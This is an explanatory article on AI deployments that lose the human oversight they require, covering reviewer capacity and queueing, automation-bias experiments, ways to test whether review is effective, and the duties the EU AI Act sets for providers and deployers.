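# Suspending or conditioning AI deployments when required human oversight is unavailable

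## What does it mean for required oversight to be unavailable?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system or review its outputs, and have the power to correct, override or stop it. Many laws, government policies and company commitments make such oversight a deployment condition, which must be met before a system may start or continue operating. They mostly do this where an error can seriously affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. EU law calls AI used in these settings high-risk, and US federal policy calls it high-impact. But reviewers cost money, and they fall ill, resign and run out of hours. When this leaves a system without the required oversight, whoever runs it has to decide whether it may keep running.

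Suppose a benefits office pays a monthly allowance to people on low incomes. Its AI system compares each file with tax and employment records and recommends stopping payments that look mistaken. Under the office's rules, a caseworker must approve each recommendation before a payment stops. Then five of the ten caseworkers who do this leave, and a hiring freeze prevents the office from replacing them. The system continues to produce as many recommendations as before.

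Several things can happen next without anyone feeling that they have made a decision. The remaining caseworkers can spend half as long on each file, or keep their old pace and let a backlog grow. A manager can also ask the software supplier to change a setting so that a recommendation takes effect after ten days unless somebody objects. Only the new setting breaks the written rule, but people can also lose their allowance when caseworkers approve recommendations too quickly to review the files properly.

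The office is imaginary, but it is close to real ones. A 2025 US law will make most states pay part of the cost of food aid (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) if they get 6% or more of payments wrong. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have bought AI to flag problem cases, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions on untested systems. Agencies are also short of staff. In Connecticut Public's *Food banks continue to see increased need as SNAP requirements shift* (2026), Erin McAleer, who runs the anti-hunger group Project Bread, says the Massachusetts benefits agency has too few caseworkers and drops around 85% of calls.

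### Forms of oversight

The office could require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. It could instead let the system stop payments by itself while a supervisor watches a screen and intervenes when something looks wrong. It could also rely on people who lose their payments to appeal to a human reviewer, or have an auditor check a sample of past decisions every few months. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate.

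Practitioners usually call the approver a "human in the loop" and the live monitor a "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test of whether the decision would take effect if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them, if it would. If nobody comes to work, recommendations pile up behind a gate and payments continue, whereas a system with a switch goes on stopping payments with nobody there to object. The manager's ten-day setting therefore changes the caseworkers' role in kind, from gate to switch, even if it looks like a small configuration change. Baum and Laux note that a standard scale of automation levels treats this step, from "acts if the human approves" to "acts unless the human vetoes in time", as just another increment.

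A gate isn't always better for the people affected. In the imaginary office, payments continue when a recommendation goes unanswered, but if the same software screened new applications, an applicant whose case went unanswered would receive nothing. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, allows the system to queue cases for human review but not to reject anyone on its own. This rule protects people from automatic refusal but doesn't help those waiting in a queue that nobody is reviewing.

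Appeals and audits need fewer people, since most decisions never reach a reviewer, but they happen after the event, and a correction that comes years later leaves most of the damage in place. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that sent automated notices accusing tens of thousands of residents of wrongly taking benefits. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not pay what they were told they owed, and that the state finalised a $20 million settlement only in 2024.

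Each form of oversight also weakens in its own way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that approvers start to rubber-stamp decisions as volume rises, live monitors lose vigilance, and people who review only aggregate performance notice harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the forms according to the stakes, with individual approval reserved for decisions involving large sums or vulnerable people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design for a hospital, where a radiologist corrects single reports, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. An organisation built this way can lose one layer and still have some oversight, although the remaining layers may act too slowly to help the current patient.

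### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control, two terms that much regulation uses interchangeably. Control operates before or during a system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place through policy and governance, or after the system has acted, and involves detecting failures, repairing them and giving managers a reason to avoid future ones. On their account, oversight can prevent harm only if it can trigger some control, such as a working stop button for a supervisor who notices a bad run of terminations.

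In this vocabulary, the caseworker's approval is a form of control, though under the EU's AI Act and most policies it would count as human oversight. The legal usage is too settled to change, but the distinction is useful because some controls work with nobody on duty. A programmed limit that bars the system from recommending termination for households with children works as well with five caseworkers as with ten. Manheim and Homewood's extreme case is a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers keep it safe by fixing its limits in advance.

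That approach requires someone to specify in advance every situation in which the limits must hold, which is hard to do for benefits cases. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the examples of undocumented hardship and income records that conflict with what a claimant declared, and recommends that a system refer such cases to a person. So the office's risk when caseworkers leave depends partly on how much protection it had already built into the software and partly on how many of its cases are unusual.

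### Five ways oversight can be missing

Sometimes oversight is unavailable because an organisation never staffed the role. Arkansas used an algorithm to set home-care hours under Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically" for more than a year and a half. Arkansas had lacked a person able to judge the algorithm from the start, so the failure dates from the decision to deploy it.

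Temporary absence is more ordinary, such as during a strike, a holiday, or the months between a resignation and a replacement. It can also last only seconds. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, who was supposed to be monitoring the road, was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that US accident investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to ensure that the driver was paying attention.

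The five remaining caseworkers are overloaded. They are competent and entitled to intervene, but their workload exceeds their oversight capacity, the number of cases they can properly examine in a given time. A similar overload developed quickly in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for human confirmation. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, that requests spiked, and that the backlog delayed replies and added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

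In an office, overloaded reviewers can seem to be working normally because they keep approving work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction), who stop paying close attention when they must confirm step after step. Some deployments make overload likely from the start. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that where anyone may submit AI-generated work, output can grow faster than the capacity to review it, whereas a hospital that controls its own caseload may be able to keep pace.

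Oversight can also be nominal, when the person formally in charge lacks the time, skill, information or authority to change the outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Hiring more advisers would have eased the workload but would not have stopped managers from blocking overrides. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills needed to oversee it, so a reviewer who was qualified at launch may no longer be qualified two years later, even in the same job.

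Finally, a technical failure can cut off all of a system's remote overseers at once, however many are on shift. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders in an earthquake or fire. But Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, so the episode is better evidence about overload than about lost connections.

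One staff shortage can lead to several of these conditions in turn. In the benefits office, some staff are absent, which overloads those who remain. If the office then replaces the absent staff with temporary workers who aren't authorized to override the system, its oversight becomes nominal even though every position is filled.

### From holding one decision to withdrawing the system

Shutting the system down is one of the most severe responses to unavailable oversight. The mildest is a hold, which keeps one output or action from taking effect until a person has reviewed it. Meanwhile, the system still reads files, and decisions that have cleared review still go out. A hold needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed software architecture for AI agents, gives each approval request a deadline and applies a preset safe default if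 nobody answers by then. For the benefits office, the safe default is presumably that the payment continues. The manager's ten-day setting uses the same mechanism with the opposite default.

Throttling reduces the volume or range of what the system does until it matches oversight capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. Once the load exceeds that maximum, the operator must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A throttled benefits system might examine half as many files so that reviewers can still read every recommendation in full. As a result, the office would find some mistaken payments later or not at all.

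A stronger step is to restrict the system to low-risk uses. The office might stop all termination recommendations but still use the software to remind claimants about missing documents. Gaube and colleagues give a medical example, in which a hospital committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients. The protection depends on how well the organisation judges which uses are harmless enough to run with little review.

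Suspension stops the whole system for a time. The work passes to a fallback, which in the office means five caseworkers choosing files by hand and checking fewer of them. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service on the Saturday evening and, according to another Fortune (2025) report, resumed it on Sunday evening. The company could not simply switch the cars off, because a car stopped in an intersection is a hazard, so it told them to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Koopman thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Stopping that early requires somebody with permission to order it, and the EDPS checklist includes the question of whether operators can halt an entire system without fear of reprisal.

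Permanent withdrawal ends the use, but the office keeps its records and its duties to people already harmed. It makes most sense when nobody expects the missing oversight to become available, or when the system depends too heavily on its overseers. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its operator has dealt with the risks.

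Waymo also responded in a way that doesn't fit on this scale. It said that its confirmation protocols dated from early deployment, and it began updating the cars to handle dark signals "more decisively". This closes the gap by requiring less human oversight. If driving data show that the confirmations added little safety, the change is sensible engineering. But an operator that only wants to spend less on reviewers could make the same change and give the same explanation.

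### Two opposed intuitions

Many people feel that oversight was never a real safeguard if it is allowed to lapse without consequence. If caseworker approval was the reason for trusting the system with people's income, losing half the caseworkers removes much of that reason. An office that can run its software unsupervised without penalty also has little incentive to fill vacancies. De Liban says that he sympathises with governments seeking efficiency, but that officials must either vet these tools properly or use "a lower-tech way of administering their programs". Manheim and Homewood likewise put the burden on developers and deployers, who must make a case that their supervision is sufficient for the risk, which takes more than saying that there is a human in the loop.

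The opposing intuition is that organisations often buy these systems because they are short of people, so a rule that requires people can defeat the purpose. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services agency, told a state senate subcommittee that an AI tool had read 17,500 food-aid cases in three months, far more than a person or a team could manage in a year. If a human had to reread every case, most of that gain would disappear. The realistic alternative may be unread files and dropped calls, not a fully staffed office with time for each file. *Flow-by-Flow* lists a blunt form of this view, that nominal oversight is acceptable if AI errs less than humans.

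The blunt form depends on error rates that an agency may not have. When Michigan Public reported on Knezek's tool, the American Civil Liberties Union was still asking the state for evidence that it worked, particularly on complicated applications and those from second-language speakers, where results could be bad even if the average was good. But the demand for consequences also settles less than it seems to, because a hold and throttling are both consequences, and either would let much of the benefits office's work continue while it recruits. The two intuitions conflict most when the shortage looks permanent and the work cannot wait, as with food-aid applications that nobody has time to read. The answer then depends on whether unreviewed decisions would hurt applicants more than the delay does.

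## How can one tell that oversight is missing?

A vacant post shows up on a staff list, but overloaded and nominal reviewers are harder to detect because they are at their desks approving cases. An organisation can start by calculating whether its reviewers could do the work it gives them, then test whether they catch mistakes.

### Counting cases and reviewers

Oversight capacity follows from four numbers:

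cases per day = reviewers × working hours × utilisation ÷ hours per case

Utilisation is the share of working time that reviewers spend on cases rather than on meetings, phone calls and other interruptions. Suppose the imaginary benefits office grows into a state-wide service whose software makes 1,200 recommendations a day. A careful review takes 12 minutes (0.2 hours), and each caseworker has 6 hours a day for reviews, at 80% utilisation. Each can review 6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 24 cases a day, so the service needs 50 caseworkers. If it has only 20, they can review 480 cases, and the other 720 cannot get a proper review that day.

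A manager might still assign all 1,200 cases to the 20 caseworkers. Each would then have 60 cases to review in 6 hours, which allows at most 6 minutes a case, or 4.8 minutes at the usual 80% utilisation. One can detect this from an agency's reported figures, without watching the caseworkers. If the agency reports 1,200 full reviews a day, 20 reviewers and a 12-minute standard, at least one of those figures is wrong.

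The 12-minute figure is the easiest to manipulate, since a manager can hide the shortage by changing it to 5, so it should be based on a test. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example of such a test, although its reviewer was an AI model and its results don't directly measure human performance. The model checked briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up only a limited number of them. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. An agency could give caseworkers files with known mistakes and different amounts of time, then set the required review time at the point where they catch an acceptable share of the mistakes.

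*Counting the Bandages* also calculates when full checking saves time. If each lookup takes 3 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours, checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes and saves time overall when more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of briefs contain an error. A benefits agency that counted only its own losses this way would review too little, because the claimant bears much of the harm from a wrongly stopped payment.

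If the agency sends only some recommendations to a person, the number of cases needing review can change too, and two products with nearly the same advertised accuracy can need quite different staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,200 recommendations a day, the first would need about 470 reviews and 20 caseworkers, and the second about 355 reviews and 15 caseworkers.

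*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on how competent the reviewers are. If the software forwards only its low-confidence outputs, caseworkers never see the mistakes in its high-confidence ones. Every measure of the caseworkers' performance could look excellent while those mistakes go through.

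### Why a fully busy reviewer is a warning sign

A budget office may see 80% utilisation as waste. The trouble with raising it is that cases don't arrive at even intervals and don't take equal time. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random, and the length of a review also varies randomly around its average. The average wait before a review begins is then:

average wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

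If reviews take 12 minutes and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, cases wait an average of 12 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 48 minutes. If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 12 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 228 minutes, almost five times as long for about 19% more work.

Reviewers can't use idle time to get ahead on files that haven't arrived yet. When several difficult files arrive together, the backlog therefore shrinks only during time that new arrivals don't fill. That time averages 12 minutes an hour at 80% utilisation and 3 minutes at 95%. At 100% there is none, and the queue has no stable length.

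Real offices differ from the model in ways that mostly shorten waits. Cases wait less when several reviewers share one queue, and less again when all reviews take about the same time. But sharing a queue doesn't help once cases arrive faster than the team can review them. The 20 caseworkers in the state-wide service fall behind by 720 cases a day, so after five working days 3,600 cases are waiting, enough to occupy the team for seven and a half days even if no new ones arrived. A team can easily reach the limit of its capacity. If 20 reviewers are working at 95% of capacity and one calls in sick, the remaining 19 are at 100%.

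### Indicators of effective review

Having enough hours doesn't guarantee a good review. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. An agency often can't observe that result directly, because some people who wrongly lose a payment never complain. It therefore has to check the conditions that make good review likely. The reviewer needs the competence to recognise a mistake, time to look for it, information beyond the system's own summary, authority to change the outcome, and a judgement formed independently of the system's. Legal definitions of meaningful review differ between jurisdictions but include some of these conditions.

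Each condition has at least one rough indicator. Review time and queue age help show whether reviewers have enough time. Comparing the override rate with the system's known error rate gives some indication of their authority. Planted errors test both competence and information, because a reviewer cannot catch a mistake that the screen doesn't show. An agency can test independence by comparing what reviewers decide with and without seeing the system's recommendation. All of these indicators can mislead, and a manager under pressure can improve most of them without improving oversight.

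Review time is better at revealing missing oversight than at confirming that oversight took place. A caseworker who approves a 40-page file in 20 seconds has not reviewed it, but a file that stays open for 12 minutes may have sat unread during a phone call. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking AI suggestions spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether their judgment was right or wrong. A minimum review time is also easy to game, because staff can leave a file open until they are allowed to approve it.

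Queue age, or how long cases have been waiting, falls when reviewers work well, but also when they stop reading the cases. An office can also reset it overnight by letting old recommendations take effect automatically. Queue age is therefore most useful alongside review time. Under the capacity formula, if volume rises or staff leave, a service without slack must either shorten its reviews or let the queue grow. If an agency in that position reports neither change, it has probably removed cases from review or is measuring badly.

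The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. If a careful audit finds that 96 of the 1,200 recommendations (8%) are mistaken, and caseworkers override 12 a day, they accept at least 84 of the mistaken ones. Overriding 96 a day would match the error rate exactly, but the caseworkers could still be rejecting 96 correct recommendations and accepting all the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring two rates. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, and overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions that they reject. An agency needs both rates, and can only measure them if someone establishes the right answer for a sample of cases. A target for overrides would be worse than no target, since staff could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

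Reviewers' independence is harder to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers form their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and auditing a sample of their agreements for rubber-stamping. An agency could have caseworkers decide first in a random subset of files. If they reach the software's answer in 75% of those files, but approve 97% when they see the recommendation first, the software is influencing many decisions. Some of that influence may be justified, because the recommendation may reflect a tax record that the caseworker overlooked. The audit has to establish whether the recommendation was correct in the cases where it changed the decision.

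### Planted errors

The most direct test is to put known mistakes into reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends using invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. For replays, it suggests first establishing the right answer with ample time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The difference shows how much the workload reduces what they catch. In a live benefits system, the agency must make sure that a planted termination cannot stop anyone's payment if the reviewer misses it.

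The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on which errors the agency plants. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of a table. They caught 31% of conceptual errors, in which the definition of what to count was misapplied. These reviewers would have scored well on a test made up of swapped digits, even if the system they oversaw mostly made conceptual errors.

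Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that would reveal this problem: a checker's miss rate on the system's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 means the planted test is representative, and a higher ratio means the checker shares some of the system's blind spots. If Beck's participants took a test with only swapped digits (18% missed) while the real errors were conceptual (69% missed), the ratio would be about 3.8. Ghanem writes mainly about software that AI both builds and tests, but applies the same reasoning to people. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view, Ghanem notes, is no longer independent of it.

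Planted-error tests also need a reasonable number of cases. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they score 80%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A small office may need months to collect enough results, and its staff may change in that time. Scores can also be inflated if reviewers learn to recognise the test files or managers announce the test week. Even so, a planted-error test is harder to pass by accident than the other measures, because a reviewer who approves everything scores zero.

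### What experiments on overseers find

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes some of the clearest evidence for it, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

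Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, compared physicians who received erroneous advice from a language model with physicians who received error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group with erroneous advice scored about 14 percentage points lower. All of the physicians had training in using AI and none had to consult it, so they had the competence and authority that a policy would ask for.

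The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested overseers on a different problem, discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants performed. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. One group chose without AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

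The researchers told the third group that relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate. The professionals also saw how much each characteristic contributed to a grade, and were free to disagree. They still followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they chose against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

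The overseers often disagreed with the AI. Even when it strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. An override report would have shown frequent disagreement, but the disagreements often followed the overseers' own preferences and did not remove the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They had only a few euros at stake and no career consequences, so the experiment doesn't predict how much discrimination would occur at a real bank. It does show that overseers with time, a warning and the right to disagree may still not prevent discrimination.

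Beck and colleagues studied a task closer to the routine checking that a benefits office does. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had actually written the suggestions so that they could control the errors. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66%). An office that mainly fears wrongful terminations would still be worse off with the extra typing, because a missed error matters more to it than a needless correction. Many offices likewise make rejecting a suggestion more work than approving it, by requiring a written reason only for an override. *Data Governance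 for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for both.

A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference, perhaps because people were already trying or because the bonus was small. Attitudes to AI mattered more, since sceptical participants caught more of its errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Difficulty seems to matter too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify, which would fit the low catch rate for conceptual errors.

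People who oversee AI agents have to review longer and less familiar material. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey which found that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied primarily on human evaluation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote software containing hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, even though their detection of defects varied a lot. Asking reviewers whether they feel in control, or counting their clicks, is therefore a poor check on oversight.

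A better interface may not solve this. Across three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in the usual step-by-step display. A new design that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. A supplier applying the capacity formula could cite the faster reviews to claim that each reviewer can handle more cases, even though the reviews were not meaningfully more accurate.

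There is less evidence on workload. The JRC's professionals judged 12 pairs and Beck's participants ten tables, so neither experiment is much help in predicting how well a caseworker reviews the sixtieth file of the day. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had little time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Real reviewers might do better than the experiments suggest because they know the work and are accountable for it, or worse because they have to sustain the effort all year.

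### Is human oversight a check that people can perform?

Ben Green (2021), who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, drew a much broader conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind. He reviewed 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful".

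Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They don't reliably distinguish good algorithmic advice from bad, and they often make decisions worse when they use their discretion. Second, and as a result, a government that hesitates to adopt a risky algorithm can adopt it after adding a human overseer, who makes the decision look safe without making it safe. When harm occurs, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame without having had real control. On this argument, an oversight requirement can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the algorithm itself.

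Some evidence suggests that human overseers make algorithms more acceptable without making them better. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment with 292 people and found that involving a human made participants more willing to use automated recommendations but made their decisions less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that the White House's recent AI framework and emerging state laws still rely on human review.

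Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

The usual reply is that whether oversight works depends on the conditions. Gaube and colleagues treat effectiveness as something an organisation can design and evaluate, by choosing suitable people, giving them time and tools, and making clear who may intervene. They also accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that in some settings people may be unable to oversee a system at all. One success, which Green himself discusses, comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of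 child neglect were less likely to follow an algorithm's risk score when the score was wrong.

A comparison of experiments also supports the reply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that suited their expertise, while five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace who had no stake in the answer. Studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none. Circumstances outside the task may matter too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Unlike participants in an earlier study, the civil servants did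 not follow advice selectively, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

Neither side's evidence supports a general claim about what human overseers can do. Green is right that naming an overseer is not evidence of protection, and the mammogram and JRC studies show that using real professionals is not enough. But people who catch 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another are of some use, though not reliable. Whether they provide adequate oversight depends on which errors the system makes and how serious each one is.

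The practical disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Green would also require evidence before deployment. They differ mostly on who should judge the evidence, since Green doesn't want to leave that to an agency that has already decided to buy the system. If oversight is acceptable only under tested conditions, approval should last only as long as those conditions do. For example, if 50 caseworkers pass a test while handling 24 files a day each, the result isn't evidence that 20 caseworkers would pass while handling 60 each.

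### Setting a budget for reviewers

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, describes a maximum load per reviewer. The operator sets this limit for a given period and separately for each level of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the operator slows the system, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. The operator also tracks the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time per case, and how often reviewers escalate cases, override the system and catch planted errors.

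In the state-wide benefits service, each caseworker has 288 minutes of review time a day, enough for 24 files of 12 minutes. Suppose one AI agent looks for large undeclared incomes and another looks for small overpayments. Once the 20 caseworkers have 480 files for the day, the service pauses the small-overpayment agent. If the queue is still too long, the other agent slows down until it produces new recommendations only as fast as caseworkers finish old ones. Counting minutes would work better than counting files, because a day of unusually complicated cases could stay within the 480-file limit and still overload the team.

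Without a limit on how many files each caseworker reviews a day, a staff shortage leads to shorter reviews, which managers may never notice. A limit means the shortage leads to fewer recommendations instead, which reduces the savings that justified the software. That gives managers a reason to hire, but also a reason to raise the limit to 40 files a day, so the limit needs to rest on evidence they cannot simply change. An agency could compare what its caseworkers catch with ample time with what they catch at 24, 40 and 60 files a day, then set the limit below the load at which they begin to miss substantially more.

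The framework also allows automated rules to handle low-risk, reversible actions, so an agency short of reviewers can get around the limit by relabeling cases as low-risk until its reviewers can handle the rest. Auditing a random sample of the low-risk cases would show whether the agency is labeling them honestly, though it would take some reviewer time. Turning such a limit into an enforceable suspension rule is a separate drafting problem.

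The proposal includes no trial results, and it suits some kinds of work better than others. Slowing the system down relieves reviewers when the AI generates the cases, for example by searching existing files for overpayments. But new applications for benefits keep arriving however slowly the software runs. If the service slows the software that reads them, applications wait to be read instead of waiting for a caseworker's review, and only more reviewers or faster safe decisions will shorten the queue.

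## What do AI laws require when oversight cannot be provided?

A limit on reviewers' workload is binding only once a law, regulator or contract adopts it. AI laws often require human oversight, but few specify what must happen to a system when that oversight is unavailable. The EU's AI Act is among the most detailed, but lawyers could still reasonably disagree about whether it requires an understaffed office to switch its system off.

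### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The Act's high-risk list includes software that helps public authorities grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. If the imaginary state-wide benefits service were in an EU country, it would be the deployer of a high-risk system, and its software supplier would be the provider.

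The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse any result. They must also have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

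Article 14 gives a person the ability to stop the system but doesn't require the system to stop by itself when that person is away. A provider could therefore comply fully and still deliver software that keeps producing recommendations when no one is overseeing it. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act doesn't define a safe state either. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. A regulator can check whether an agency named and trained an overseer, but Bauer considers this poor evidence that the overseer could do the job.

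The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to use the AI system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It sets no minimum number of overseers or minimum time per case. "Support" could plausibly include time, since training and authority can't make up for giving a caseworker 4.8 minutes to review a file that needs 12.

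Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Because the freedom exists for carrying out those measures, it more naturally covers how an agency staffs the reviews, for example with contractors or a shared queue, than whether it staffs them. An agency might still cite it to defend employing 20 caseworkers where the work needs 50.

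### Does a staff shortage trigger suspension?

Article 26(5) contains the general duty to suspend. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay.

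On a narrow reading, a staff shortage doesn't trigger the duty in Article 26(5), which concerns dangers that remain when a deployer follows the instructions. An agency that skips the reviews its instructions call for isn't following them, so it is breaking Article 26(1) and probably 26(2). Its continued use of the system is unlawful, but the consequence is a fine or a regulator's order.

Other parts of Article 26 support the narrow reading. A public authority that finds a system missing from the EU's database "shall not use that system", and police who are refused permission for certain biometric searches must stop immediately. The legislators wrote no comparable provision for missing overseers. Perez also reads Article 26(5) as covering risks that compliant use may still present, and adds that the Act gives deployers no independent way to find those risks.

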